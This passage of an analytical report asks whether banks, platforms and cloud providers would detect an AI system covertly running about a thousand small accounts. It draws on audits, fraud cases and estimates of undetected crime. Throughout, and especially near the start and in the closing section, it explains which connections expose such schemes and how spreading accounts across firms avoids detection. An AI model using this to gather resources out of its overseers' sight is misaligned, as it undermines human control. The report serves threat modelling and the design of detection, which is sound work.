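If the accounts had none of this in common, no graph method could find them, but they would also be less useful to their operator. The operator could not combine the money for a large purchase, or use the machines together on one task, without creating some connection between accounts. A scheme may therefore be easiest to detect when its operator starts to use what it has gathered. That could still be too late, and an operator that only wanted to run a thousand separate copies of itself might need very few connections.

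Spreading the accounts over several firms hides connections between them. One firm might see only where the money came from, and another only what it paid for. Splitting the accounts also weakens the sum test. If six firms of equal size each monitored a sixth of the million accounts, a total of about $12.7 million a year could escape detection, compared with $5.2 million if one firm monitored them all.

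### Who pools the records

In the United States, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 protects financial institutions from lawsuits for sharing information about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing. Participation is voluntary, and a bank needs a suspicion before it can share anything. The protection does not cover social networks or cloud providers, so it would not help a bank and a cloud provider combine what they know about the same operator.

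This kind of sharing could still make caught accounts more likely to be linked to each other, since comparing them works much less well when each firm keeps its files to itself. Firms would only have to share the cases they already regarded as suspicious, including small ones that seemed harmless alone, rather than the records of all their customers.

In April 2024, Singapore's central bank and six large banks launched COSMIC, a platform where the banks can share information about a customer who shows enough warning signs of certain financial crimes, such as the misuse of companies. COSMIC makes it harder for a customer rejected by one bank to start again at another, but it was designed for corporate customers. A thousand people with small personal accounts would fall outside it, even if some of them showed warning signs.

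Five Dutch banks came closer to pooled detection in 2020, when they founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands. It combined their transaction records under pseudonyms and searched for patterns that no single bank could see, without needing a suspect first. Mathematically, this is the better arrangement for detection, but it did not include cloud providers or online platforms.

Pooling records also meant monitoring many innocent customers. The European Union's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, allows institutions to form partnerships to share information, but limits them mainly to customers who present a higher risk or need further checks to establish whether they do. The Dutch banks began to wind down their joint monitoring in 2024. Under the new rules, a bank would need some reason to single out one of the thousand accounts before it could compare that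 account with those at other banks.

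## Controlled tests of gatekeepers

Firms do not publish how often they catch accounts that draw little attention, or how often catching one leads them to the others. Outsiders who pose as customers can try to measure both, because they know how many false customers they used and can count the ones the gatekeeper missed.

### Shell companies and bank accounts

A shell company exists only on paper but can hold a bank account, which makes it useful to people who want to hide their identity. International rules therefore require the agents who sell such companies to identify the real owner. To test whether agents comply, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers in *Global Shell Games*, ranging from harmless consultants to corrupt officials and terrorist financiers. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 agents in 182 countries. BYU News' *Money laundering made easy* reports that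 nearly half of the agents did not collect the identification the law required.

In small trials before the main experiment, agents in tax havens were much more likely than American agents to insist on an authenticated copy of a passport, according to Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists*. When an American radio journalist repeated the exercise in 2012, an agent in Belize followed the rules, while one in Delaware sold the company without asking any questions. The main experiment was run in 2011 and 2012 (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*), so it is poor evidence of what agents do today.

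The original three researchers then tested banks. They legally set up companies in several countries and emailed about 5,000 banks three times each to ask about opening an account. *Behavioral Institutionalism*, a conference draft by Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), reports 15,563 approaches and 3,532 replies, a response rate of 22.7 per cent.

The emails differed in how suspicious they should have looked. Some companies were from Australia or New Zealand. Others were from Papua New Guinea or Bangladesh, which rank badly for corruption, or from Pakistan, which the researchers chose to signal a risk of terrorist financing. Some emails said the owner would not reveal his identity. Banks are supposed to ask more of riskier customers, and 116 scholars the researchers surveyed expected them to.

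*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports in its summary that banks "only marginally differentiated—if they differentiated at all" between high-risk and low-risk companies. The draft shows that more banks did refuse the two most alarming approaches, from Pakistan and from the owner who demanded secrecy, but that banks didn't respond to risk by asking for more documents. They were just as indifferent to reward: a company with a turnover of $30 million got about the same treatment as one with $500,000. About 7,000 smaller firms that help customers open accounts reacted to risk even less than the banks did.

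The researchers suggest that bank employees follow manuals and checklists for what to request from a new customer. These are meant to spare employees from judging each case, and as a result everybody gets much the same request.

This insensitivity is more worrying than a low average would be. A bank that turned away only one bad applicant in ten would still be useful if those were the most suspicious, and a regulator could improve its screening by publishing better warning signs. But if obvious warning signs hardly change what a bank does, a new list describing accounts run by AI would not change much either. Banks do use such lists once money is moving, as the reports of suspected human smuggling showed, so the problem may be limited to opening accounts.

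The thousand accounts would give off few warning signs anyway, so detecting them depends on what banks and agents require of every applicant. Here the result is less bleak, because a bank that asks all applicants for the same documents doesn't exempt small accounts. However, in about a third of the replies that specified identity documents, the bank or agent did not say that they had to belong to the company's real owner, so a stand-in's documents might have been enough.

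Most of the banks never replied, and most of that silence was ordinary unresponsiveness rather than a way of screening out dubious emails. Before the experiment, Findley and colleagues sent the banks harmless questions, and about 75 per cent did not answer those either. They also telephoned 95 of the silent banks and failed to get through to more than three quarters of them. Some of the silence was probably screening, since companies from every other country got fewer replies than those from Australia and New Zealand.

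A better objection is that an email exchange shows only what a bank says it will ask for, not whether an employee would have spotted something wrong in the documents or whether the bank's software would have flagged the account six months later.

### Invented applicants for health insurance

An audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) followed fake customers for longer. GAO invented people and applied in their names for subsidised health insurance on the federal marketplace, which most American states use. Like a bank, the marketplace has to verify strangers remotely, and it then pays money on their behalf every month. The government paid nearly $124 billion in these subsidies in 2024, including those paid through state-run marketplaces.

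According to GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025), the marketplace approved all four people for whom the auditors applied in October 2024. For 2025 the auditors applied for 20 people, including the original four, and the marketplace approved 19. They dropped the other application when an insurance broker stopped answering them. The marketplace later cancelled one policy because the auditors had not sent proof of citizenship. The other 18 were still active in September 2025 and cost the government more than $10,000 a month. Tests for 2014 to 2016 had similar results.

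The automated checks worked better than these results suggest. They flagged all four of the 2024 applicants, although the marketplace still accepted them. The two who applied online failed the first identity check, as the auditors had expected, because invented people have no credit history. The marketplace cleared them after receiving fictitious documents. For the two who applied through brokers, software flagged the Social Security numbers as unverified, and the brokers got the applications accepted by phoning the marketplace's call centre. The marketplace even told one applicant that it had confirmed their income from documents that nobody had sent.

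The 2025 figures give a rough estimate of the monthly catch rate, *h* in the model of exposure. If all 19 policies began in January, they had run for about 171 account-months by the end of September, with one cancellation. That makes *h* about 0.6 per cent, close to the 0.5 per cent assumed in the model. The agreement is partly luck, because with a single cancellation the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.015 to 3.3 per cent. The rate at a health insurance marketplace is also a doubtful guide to the rate at a payment firm.

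In fairness to the marketplace, the auditors applied so late in 2024 that the deadlines for sending documents fell after the coverage had ended. This doesn't explain what happened in 2025, when officials had most of a year. GAO warns that its results illustrate possible weaknesses and do not represent enrolment as a whole. Officials said they were addressing the weaknesses, and in August 2025 they closed the special enrolment route that the 2024 applicants had used.

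### Bought likes and followers

The longest series of tests comes from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. Since 2019 its researchers have bought likes, comments, views and followers from companies that sell them, then counted how many remained weeks later. In the first round, Bay and Fredheim spent €300 and identified 18,739 accounts that had delivered the purchased engagement. About four in five of the purchases were still online after four weeks. The researchers reported a sample of the accounts to the platforms, and more than 95 per cent of those were still active three weeks later.

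In the latest round, from September to November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts bought engagement for 126 posts on seven platforms and traced it to 30,011 accounts (*Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2026). Within five weeks, the platforms had removed an average of 50.4 per cent of these accounts, compared with 13 per cent in 2024 and about 20 per cent in 2021.

Results varied widely between platforms. The Russian network VKontakte removed 96 per cent, X 82 per cent, YouTube and Bluesky 55 per cent each, Facebook 39 per cent, Instagram 22 per cent and TikTok 4 per cent. Each platform has equal weight in the average, so excluding VKontakte lowers it to 43 per cent.

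Removing an account doesn't necessarily undo what it did. VKontakte closed nearly all the fake accounts but left about 70 per cent of the bought engagement. After four weeks, 43 per cent of the engagement remained on X, 56 per cent on YouTube, 79 per cent on Facebook, 84 per cent on Instagram and all of it on Bluesky. The researchers give 83 per cent for TikTok in one place and 68 per cent in another. Sellers had also delivered an average of about three quarters of each order within 72 hours, so most removals came too late to affect the buyer. Similarly, an AI system would lose little when an account closed if it had already spent the account's money.

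If accounts disappear at a steady rate, X's result corresponds to an *h* of about 77 per cent a month and TikTok's to about 3.5 per cent. Both are far above the estimate from the health insurance test. An operator with a thousand such accounts would lose about 775 a month at X's rate and 35 at TikTok's.

But these accounts are among the most conspicuous fake accounts, because they sell likes to anyone who pays and move from one customer's posts to the next. The company Cyabra, which contributed an analysis to the study, compared older fake accounts with those of 2024 and 2025. It found that the newer ones keep their activity low, coordinate more loosely and write comments that fit the conversation. The removal rates are weak evidence of how often these newer accounts would be caught, and even weaker evidence for accounts that only buy computing.

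The researchers' own accounts were somewhat closer to the case of an AI using many small accounts. The researchers created four on each platform to publish the posts. Two months after the experiment began, Bluesky had removed all four and X had removed two, both citing inauthentic behaviour. Bluesky had accepted the accounts without difficulty, so later monitoring can make up for a weak check at the start.

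In one part of the experiment, after the initial set-up, a program wrote posts with a language model, used other AI tools to make pictures and videos, and published the results without human help. This worked on all seven platforms tested. The program followed a fixed routine and was not an agent making its own plans, but the result suggests that none of the platforms reliably stopped software from running an account.

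Telling the platforms which accounts were fake did not help much either. Five weeks after the purchases, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of the accounts. Five days later, no platform had removed more than a quarter of them. Facebook had removed nearly a quarter, X 2.5 per cent and VKontakte 2 per cent. The rates for X and VKontakte must be low partly because these platforms had already removed most of the fake accounts, and those left to report were presumably the ones that looked most genuine to them.

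When the researchers bought fake comments for adverts they had placed, none appeared on TikTok and almost none on Facebook, but Instagram ended up with more than three times the number ordered. Meta owns both Facebook and Instagram, so its poor result on Instagram can hardly be due to a lack of technical ability. However, the seller may have failed to deliver on TikTok and Facebook for reasons of its own, and the test included too few sellers to rule that out.

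A platform could reasonably defend leaving the researchers' own 28 accounts alone, because the centre's purchases were small and its posts were deliberately unpolitical. Meta, for example, openly gives priority to fake accounts that seek to cause harm. That defence does not cover the 30,011 accounts that delivered the engagement, because they also served other customers. Some amplified pro-Kremlin posts or videos glorifying the Chinese armed forces, and others promoted cryptocurrency scams.

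TikTok was the only platform to discuss the results with the researchers. It said its enforcement had improved from year to year, and either figure for its remaining fake engagement supports this, since nearly 100 per cent had survived in 2024. TikTok then removed the fake engagement from a sample of posts the researchers had shown it, but not from the posts they hadn't shown it.

### Whether anyone connected the accounts

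| Gatekeeper and date of test | What the researchers tried | Share caught | Time to detection | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-formation agents, 2011–12 (history) | Over 7,400 emails asking for anonymous companies | Just over half of agents collected the required identification | First contact | Stopped, if the customer could not comply |
| Banks, draft of 2021 | 15,563 emails from shell companies | No single figure, and warning signs made little difference | First contact | Some applications stopped, few flagged as risky |
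| US health insurance marketplace, 2024 | 4 invented people | None | None within two months | Flagged |
| US health insurance marketplace, 2025 | 20 invented people, 19 approved | 1 of the 19 | Within nine months | One account stopped |
| Social networks, 2019 (history) | Engagement from 18,739 accounts | About a fifth of the engagement | Within four weeks | Stopped after delivery |
| Social networks, 2025 | Engagement from 30,011 accounts | 50 per cent of accounts on average, from 4 to 96 per cent | Within five weeks | Stopped, mostly after delivery |

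None of these tests measured linkage. The bank experiment was designed to avoid it, with Findley and colleagues waiting three months between approaches to each bank so that the bank would not notice the study. The auditors ran all 20 of their invented people at once, which could have been a small test of linkage, but the marketplace cancelled the one policy it did because of a missing document, not because it resembled the others.

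TikTok's reaction to the sample is more informative. TikTok knew that the posts it had been shown were part of a larger experiment, and it could have traced the accounts that engaged with them to their other activity. It either did not look for the rest of the experiment or did not find it. This is an anecdote from one platform and one set of posts, but it fits the model's worst case, in which a firm deals with what it has caught and goes no further.

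The health insurance records contain a larger natural experiment. A Social Security number is supposed to belong to one person, so policies that share a number are among the easiest accounts to link. GAO found more than 29,000 numbers with over a year of subsidised coverage in 2023, and nearly 66,000 in 2024. One number appeared on over 125 policies, which together provided 71 years of coverage in a single year.

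Officials said they deliberately allow a new application under a number already in use, because the number's real owner still needs insurance if a thief has enrolled with it. They said a monthly comparison of personal details then removes duplicates. This is a sensible way to avoid punishing victims, and some of the repeated numbers are surely typing errors. Even so, 125 policies is a lot to allow under one number before checking for duplicates.

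The same marketplace did notice extreme activity under single logins. GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026) describes insurance agents' logins that made 600 to 1,000 searches for customers in a day, or submitted more than 800 enrolments. Officials suspected that several people were sharing each login. In March 2024 they began requiring agents to log in again every 12 hours instead of every 30 days, and they say the number of sessions then fell sharply. Yet confirmed complaints about unauthorised enrolments and changes of plan more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. Counting activity per login can expose a heavily used login, but it misses activity spread thinly across many logins.

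Payments can also connect accounts, and the NATO centre's experiment tested this. Its researchers paid ten sellers a total of about $230 in cryptocurrency on a single day, and Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit tried to trace the money. The investigators knew who had paid, when and how much, but could follow only four of the ten payments to the seller. One seller they identified had received about $265,000 in 681 payments over 26 months, and its address was still in use. The other six payments went into wallets where payment companies mix many customers' funds, and the public record of transactions does not show what happens inside those wallets. The companies could have traced these payments from their own records, so the investigators were limited mainly by lack of access to those records.

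The tests have also covered only some kinds of gatekeeper. The NATO centre tests social networks. *Social Media Bot Policies* (Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) widened the range to eight platforms, including Reddit and LinkedIn, and used a bot to check their rules on bots. None of these studies tested renting a computer from a cloud provider, which is where the thousand accounts would spend their money.

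A proper test of linkage would have to be very large. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of one catch exposing the whole operation, *q*, was below 2 per cent, researchers would need about 150 catches in a row that did not expose it. If gatekeepers caught 0.5 per cent of accounts a month, that would take two and a half years with a thousand accounts. The 2025 health insurance test, the longest-running of those with invented customers, had produced one catch by September. With a firm's cooperation, researchers could get a result much faster by giving its fraud team a few accounts from a planted group and seeing whether the team found the others.

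## Spread-out schemes run by people, and estimates of what is never caught

Criminals have run a thousand false accounts for years, which no researcher has done to test whether anyone would connect them. Court papers and company reports show how long some of these criminal schemes lasted, which firms had noticed something, and what ended them.

### Two schemes that ran for years

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, earned royalties on songs that almost nobody listened to. Streaming services such as Spotify divide a pool of royalties according to how many times each song is played, often paying less than a cent per play. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), alleges that in about 2017 he began opening accounts under false names and using software to play his own songs on them. From 2018, an AI music company supplied him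 with thousands of songs. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts, and prosecutors say he collected more than $10 million.

In October 2017 Smith emailed himself a summary of the business. He had 52 accounts with cloud services, each running 20 streaming accounts, for a total of 1,040. Each streaming account could play about 636 songs a day, and at half a cent per play he expected $99,216 a month. That is about $95 per account, roughly twice what each of the thousand accounts in our example spends. Smith's accounts were much stranger, though, because playing 636 songs a day means starting a new song about every two and a quarter minutes, day and night.

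Firms noticed signs of fraud early. In March 2018 a distributor, which delivers musicians' work to the streaming services, warned Smith that one of his songs fitted the usual pattern of abuse. By October it had reports from several services and planned to withdraw his releases. In March 2019 a streaming service told another distributor that it believed he was committing fraud. Smith denied everything and carried on. In March 2023 he was still assuring another distributor that he would never manipulate plays. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that collects one type of royalty from the services and pays it to songwriters, did not stop his payments until that spring, five years after the first warning.

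Smith spread the plays over a huge number of songs so that no single song stood out, but this did nothing to hide the total. In April 2023 his accounts played his AI-generated songs 80.9 million times through YouTube Music's family plans. Taylor Swift's whole catalogue had 9.3 million plays on the same plans, according to prosecutors quoted in Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs*. At his 2017 rate, Smith would have needed about 4,200 accounts for this. Anyone who had totalled the plays for each royalty recipient would have seen that something was wrong. The collective was well placed to do this because it receives data from many services, but the indictment gives no reason for the collective's decision. A judge sentenced Smith to 18 months in prison in October 2026, according to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever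 music stream fraud case* (2026).

The other long-running scheme took money directly from the public. The Federal Trade Commission (2010), the American consumer protection agency, alleged that unknown organisers had charged more than 1.3 million payment cards since at least 2006, usually once each and never more than $10. The organisers used more than a hundred fake companies to place the charges, which totalled over $10 million. The money then passed through 16 companies that at least 14 Americans had set up for the organisers, before going to accounts abroad. The case is named API Trade after one of those 16 companies.

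About 94 per cent of the charges went uncontested, and people noticed only 78,724 out of 1.35 million, according to ITBusiness.ca's *Millions plundered from unsuspecting consumers in online credit card fraud*. Just over 1,000 people complained to the commission, or about one for every 1,350 cards. The scheme was so large that even this low rate produced enough complaints to identify the fake companies.

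There were early signs in this case too. In January 2009, 14 months before the commission went to court, the Boston Globe's website carried an article about mysterious charges of around 25 cents from "Adele Services". Of the 116 fake merchant accounts that the commission uncovered, 110 were with one payment processor, First Data, which could have linked most of them without help from any other firm. The bank accounts listed in the court papers for the 16 companies that received the money add up to at least 323, including 71 held by one company.

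Payment firms can spot unauthorised charges because victims get some of them reversed. In another fraud case, the U.S. Department of Justice noted that high return rates often led banks to ask questions. But a payments broker who pleaded guilty in April 2026 had arranged for a processor to deceive banks by manipulating these rates, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General.

A processor also earns fees on fraudulent payments. In an unrelated case, First Data and a former executive agreed to pay more than $40.2 million to settle charges that included processing payments for at least four fraudulent schemes and ignoring repeated warnings (Federal Trade Commission, 2020). A cloud provider has a similar but weaker incentive to overlook fraud, and no complaints from cardholders to counteract it.

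### Two schemes that used very many accounts

From November 2007 to May 2008, Michael Largent, a Californian, used a program he had written to open or try to open more than 58,000 accounts at Google and the brokers E*Trade and Charles Schwab. He registered some of them under the names of cartoon characters. When a customer connects a bank account, such firms often send a tiny payment to check that the connection works. Largent collected these payments, which ranged from one cent to two dollars. *Plumas Lake Man Sentenced to One Year and Three Months in Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California, 2009) reports that both brokers detected the fraud independently.

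Identity checks exposed Largent. Finextra reports that Schwab learned of more than 5,000 accounts with false details in January 2008, about two months after he started. The investigation is thought to have found over 11,000 accounts that came from the same five network addresses, all belonging to Largent's internet service. Prosecutors accused him of taking somewhat more than $50,000, which is less than a dollar per account. Because he made so little from each account, he had to face the firms' checks tens of thousands of times. Even so, he continued for about four months after Schwab learned of the false accounts.

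A group that security researchers call PurpleUrchin did better. It opened accounts at cloud services that offer some free computing and used them to mine cryptocurrency. The security company Sysdig exposed the group in October 2022 after examining a suspicious package in a public software library. Sysdig found about 2,000 accounts at the cloud host Heroku, 900 at a smaller service called Buddy and 30 at GitHub, where programmers store and test code. It estimated that each free account used this way cost GitHub about $15 a month, well below the $40 in our example.

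Three months later, researchers at Palo Alto Networks, another security company, put the number of accounts at more than 130,000 and traced the group's activity back to 2019. The public count had risen more than fortyfold, partly because the group was still opening accounts and partly, no doubt, because the earlier investigators had found only some of them. Cloud firms knew about the general problem, and several had already cut their free allowances because of miners, but it was outsiders who publicly connected the accounts. They could because the accounts ran the same software and somebody had left a copy where anyone could inspect it.

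### Accounts that buy access to AI

AI developers also sell computing to strangers over the internet, so they face much the same problem as cloud providers. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the accounts had over 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 670 each. Some of the access came through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

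Few of the requests would have looked odd on their own. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any business might send. The pattern became clear only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic traced the campaigns to particular laboratories through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same operators. The accounts in one campaign shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests.

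Anthropic relied on more than volume, since it identified both MiniMax, to which it attributes over 13 million exchanges, and DeepSeek, to which it attributes only about 150,000. It caught MiniMax before the company had released the model it was training, but after millions of exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

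This is the best published evidence that a seller of computing can link thousands of accounts that each look harmless, but it comes from the company itself. Anthropic uses the case to argue for export controls that it already supported, and none of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Anthropic does not state how long the campaigns ran before it noticed them, or how many innocent customers its methods flagged. The laboratories' accounts also all sought the same kind of answer, which made them easier to link. An AI's thousand accounts might not share this weakness, because accounts working on a thousand different small jobs would produce no such pattern.

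Resellers of AI access have other customers too. Okta, which sells login software, looked into services offering AI models at 70 to 90 per cent below the normal price. One of them, Poison Claude, openly said it collected accounts with free credit, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new cloud customers, and spread its users' requests over them. A status page that its operators accidentally left open showed 881 users, 872 of them active. Another service had fewer than 1,000 users.

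Okta had little trouble finding these sellers because they had to advertise. An AI system that used the accounts itself would need no customers, so it would not have to advertise. Okta had more trouble getting other firms to act. It alerted Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attack. Cloudflare put a warning in front of Poison Claude's main site, but by mid-July 2026 it had declined to act against another address used by the same operators.

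Okta also counted over 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for an AI video service, from only 251 network addresses. Its technical report dates them to the three years from June 2023, but *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) puts them all in a single month of 2026. The attempts would be much harder to detect if they were spread over three years. Each address would then have made about one attempt every three days, which a family sharing an internet connection might do for a while, rather than about 14 a day, which almost any monitor should catch.

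Some resellers use stolen accounts, whose owners complain, instead of new ones. Kirk describes a software architect who found $25,000 of unauthorised use on his bill. With an account opened on free credit, only the provider loses money. One seller told Okta that an account created for the purpose was safer than a hacked one because firms were less likely to shut it down. He turned out to be cheating his own customers, so he is not a reliable source, but he was probably right about this.

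### Real people behind the accounts

Because false names sometimes fail identity checks, North Korea has placed IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under the identities of real people. Christina Chapman, an American in Arizona, helped such workers get jobs at 309 companies between 2020 and 2023, and they earned more than $17 million, according to the Department of Justice. Each employer saw one employee with one laptop, but employers had sent many of the laptops to Chapman's house, where the FBI seized more than 90, and some of the wages went into her accounts. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

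A single employer has little chance of seeing such a connection, but may notice what the worker does. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a computer security training company, hired a North Korean who had passed a background check and four video interviews. The company caught him when his new laptop began loading malicious software. He would not have triggered this alert if he had only done the job and collected his salary.

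The hijackers of 11 September 2001 opened American bank accounts in their own names, generally with their passports, and about $300,000 passed through the accounts, according to the *Monograph on Terrorist Financing* (2004) by the staff of the commission that investigated the attacks. No bank filed a suspicious activity report about any of the hijackers before the attacks. The staff concluded that the banks had no reason to, even with hindsight, because the deposits, withdrawals and transfers looked like those of foreign students.

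This case involves few accounts, so it is not evidence about linking accounts, but it is the clearest evidence about activity that looks ordinary. The banks recorded all of the hijackers' activity but flagged none of it. Investigators could reconstruct the finances quickly, but only after the attacks led them to the hijackers' names. Congress then passed the USA PATRIOT Act, whose requirement to verify customers' identities later helped to catch Largent. That requirement would not have stopped the hijackers, because they used their real identities.

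### What gave the schemes away

| Scheme | Size | Duration | Earlier signs | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's music streaming | Up to 10,000 accounts, over $10 million | About 7 years | Distributors and a streaming service, 2018–19 | Probably royalties converging on one person |
| API Trade | 1.35 million cards, about $10 million | About 4 years | Disputed charges, press reports in 2009 | Complaints |
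| Largent's test payments | Over 58,000 accounts opened or attempted | About 6 months | Schwab, after 2 months | Failed identity checks, then shared network addresses |
| PurpleUrchin | Over 130,000 accounts | At least 3 years | Cloud firms knew of free-account mining | A shared software package |
| Chapman's remote workers | 309 employers, $17 million | 3 years | Each employer saw only its own worker | Not public in detail; laptops and wages led to one house |
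| September 2001 hijackers | 19 men, about $300,000 in US accounts | Under 2 years | None at the banks | The attacks |
| Copying of Claude | About 24,000 accounts | Not published | Other firms saw some of the same operators | Similar requests, then linkage |
| Poison Claude | 881 users, number of accounts unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Its own advertising |

Reporting thresholds exposed none of these schemes. Unusual behaviour often led a firm to flag part of a scheme, but Smith's case shows that this can achieve little when each firm deals only with the songs or accounts it sees. Most of the operators were caught through something their activity had in common and that they could not easily split up, such as a payee, an internet connection, a piece of software or a house.

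Informants are surprisingly absent from these cases. Smith had at least four co-conspirators and paid other people to open accounts, yet the indictment mentions nobody who reported him. One of the Americans who moved money for API Trade told the judge he had worked for the scheme for four years without realising it was illegal. By contrast, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found in its 2024 survey that tips exposed 43 per cent of frauds people committed against their own employers. Smith's helpers were scattered, unlike colleagues who see each other at work, and they either shared in the profits or knew very little.

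The table does not show that linkage catches most schemes, though, because a scheme without a point of convergence, a victim or a dramatic end would have been much less likely to appear in it.

### Estimating what nobody catches

Economists have tried to estimate how much crime stays hidden. One method relies on an event that suddenly increases scrutiny of some firms but not others. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after the scandal at its client Enron. Andersen's other clients all had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine the books closely because they would be blamed for anything they missed.

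Suppose that 3 per cent of Andersen's former clients turned out to have committed fraud, compared with 1 per cent of similar firms that had kept their auditors (invented figures). If both groups cheated equally often and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud, then normal scrutiny exposes only a third. In general,

normal chance of detection = frauds found under normal scrutiny / frauds found under extra scrutiny,

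with both numbers expressed as shares of the firms in each group. The researchers did arrive at about a third. They estimated that around 10 per cent of large American public companies commit securities fraud in any given year.

The result depends on the two assumptions. If the new auditors found only 80 per cent of the frauds, the normal chance of detection would fall from 33 to 27 per cent. If Andersen's clients had been one and a half times as likely to cheat as other firms, it would rise to 50 per cent. The researchers looked for signs that Andersen's clients were worse and did not find them, so that assumption is less of a worry. But the figure applies to large companies watched by auditors, investors and journalists, and nobody audits an account that spends $40 a month.

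Banks could use the same idea. When one bank buys another, it sometimes rechecks all the acquired customers. If it found three times as many false accounts as the old bank would normally have found, that would suggest the old bank had been missing about two thirds of them. Cloud providers could recheck a random sample of customers, which would be better because the sample would not differ systematically from the rest.

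Research on cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices, has estimated their chance of being caught in a given year. In *Price Fixing: The Probability of Getting Caught*, Bryant and Eckard (1991) used American cases from 1961 to 1988 and estimated it at between 13 and 17 per cent. They assumed that cartels form at random at a steady rate and that each faces a steady risk of being caught, which let them calculate the risk from how long the cartels in the records had lasted. If caught cartels last seven years on average, for instance, the chance of being caught in a given year is 1 − exp(−1/7), or about 13 per cent. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008) applied the method to the European Union in *Cartels: The Probability of Getting Caught in the European Union* and found about 13 per cent.

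If every scheme faced the same independent risk *p* of detection each year, the share still undetected after *t* years would be (1 − p)^t. The table shows this share for *p* = 13 per cent. The last column instead assumes that half the schemes face that risk and the other half are too well hidden ever to be found.

| Years | Still undetected if all face a 13% yearly risk | Still undetected if half face that risk and half face none |
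|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 94% |
| 2 | 76% | 88% |
| 3 | 66% | 83% |
| 5 | 50% | 75% |
| 7 | 38% | 69% |
| 10 | 25% | 62% |

Even on the more hopeful assumption, half the schemes would last five years. Under the exposure formula, if the thousand accounts had 60 catches a year and about one catch in 430 exposed the whole operation, the yearly risk of exposure would be 13 per cent.

The two columns also show the method's main weakness, which is that a cartel nobody ever catches never enters the records. The researchers would therefore calculate 13 per cent in both cases. Their figure is the risk for cartels of the kind that get caught, and the average risk for all cartels is probably lower. After ten years, four out of five surviving schemes in the last column are of the kind that nobody finds.

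Ecologists estimate how many fish a lake holds by catching some, marking and releasing them, then counting how many of the next catch carry marks. If few do, the lake must hold many more fish. In *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (2014), Peter Ormosi adapted this method to European cartels by looking at how often the authorities caught the same firms again. He concluded that the authorities discover fewer than a fifth of the firms that join cartels.

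Gatekeepers could do the same with two monitors. Suppose one monitor finds 100 false accounts, another finds 80, and 20 accounts appear on both lists. The first monitor therefore caught a quarter of the accounts the second one found. If the monitors work independently, the first one's 100 accounts should also be about a quarter of all false accounts. That puts the total at about 400, of which both monitors missed about 240. But monitors tend to find the same easy cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of the total too low. The estimate also leaves out any accounts that neither monitor could ever find.

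Estimates for money laundering are far bleaker. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (2011) put the amount available for laundering at about $1.6 trillion in 2009, or 2.7 per cent of the world economy. It thought authorities seized or froze less than 1 per cent of this money, probably around 0.2 per cent. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) that authorities in the EU provisionally seized or froze 2.2 per cent of criminal proceeds and finally confiscated 1.1 per cent.

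The amounts seized are reasonably well known, at least where governments keep records. The total is a guess based on other guesses, such as how many people take drugs and what they pay. More importantly, the share of money seized is not the chance that a launderer gets caught. If the police caught every launderer, but only after each had moved $50 million and had $100,000 left, they would seize just 0.2 per cent of the money. The low percentage suggests that authorities often fail to stop schemes in time, but it is a weaker guide to whether anyone notices them.

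Based on these estimates, gatekeepers and authorities probably don't catch most quiet schemes within a year or two. The estimates can't be used to calculate a precise chance of catching the thousand accounts, because they include cases exposed by people with a reason to report them. Price-fixing companies, dishonest executives and drug dealers all have victims, rivals or colleagues with such a reason.

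### What carries over to an AI

Gatekeepers would also be slow to catch an AI system. Smith's accounts played music all night, and API Trade took money from more than a million people, yet both schemes lasted for years. An AI system that earned its money honestly would attract even less notice. But any AI system would share the human operators' weakness, because it could not combine what its accounts had gathered without creating the kind of connection that exposed most of the human schemes.

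Having no human accomplices is a less certain advantage for an AI, and might improve its chances by less than one would expect. Accomplices can talk, keep incriminating emails or make a deal with prosecutors, and an AI working alone avoids those risks. Competition authorities now offer leniency to the first cartel member that confesses, which copies of an AI system with the same aims might have no reason to accept. But accomplices seem to have played little part in exposing the schemes described here. The American cartel estimate also comes from before 1993, when the United States made its offer of leniency much more attractive, so confessions affected it less than they would affect a modern estimate.

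The lack of a legal identity could be a bigger disadvantage for an AI. Smith was a real musician with a company, so he could sign contracts and hold copyrights. When the collective stopped his royalties, his representatives wrote to it several times to insist that he had composed the music himself. The hijackers passed their banks' checks just by showing their passports. An AI has no passport, and someone would have to respond if a gatekeeper froze its account and asked to speak to the holder.

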